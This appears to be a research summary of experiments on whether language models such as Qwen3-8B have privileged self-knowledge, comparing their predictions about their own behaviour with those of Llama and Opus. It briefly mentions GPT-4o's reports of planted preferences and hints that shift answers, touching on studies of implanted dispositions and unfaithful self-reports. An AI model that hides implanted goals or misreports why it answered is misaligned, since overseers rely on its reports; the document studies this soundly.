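CHIVE's experiments can also be used to train a model to predict whether a given edit to its own conversation would change its behaviour, with the measured result as the correct answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing a hint from a question would change its behaviour. After training on CHIVE's data, which didn't target hints, its predictions were right in about 86 percent of cases where the hint was the user's opinion on a moral question, and in 65 percent where the hint was a suggested exam answer.

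This improvement could come from privileged access, meaning knowledge the model has of itself that an outside observer lacks, or from general lessons about how Qwen behaves, which any capable model might learn. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen. If Qwen had privileged access and used it, it should have predicted itself better than Llama did, but Llama did just as well. The result was the same when both models learned to predict Llama. All four trained models came close to or matched Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversations.

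Qwen's answers about itself are useful, but an investigator could get equally good ones from Llama or Opus. Comparing GPT-4o's reports of its planted preferences with other models' answers would also be informative.

The result doesn't prove that language models lack such access. *Would this change your answer?* cites an experiment by Belinda Li and others (2026) in which the same two models predicted themselves better, on the narrower question of whether a hint had changed an answer. The researchers can't explain the difference, but suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that with such varied behaviours a model needs more data before any private knowledge becomes useful.

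The training method may matter too. Guo and colleagues found that a model's reports were coupled to its current behaviour only when training penalised changed answers and used a LoRA rank of about 96. CHIVE's Qwen models used a rank of 64, and their main training had no such penalty. A version of Qwen with a penalty predicted no better, but the researchers didn't compare it with a second model. Repeating the comparison between Qwen and Llama with the penalty and a higher rank would show whether this coupling gives a model any advantage over an outside observer.
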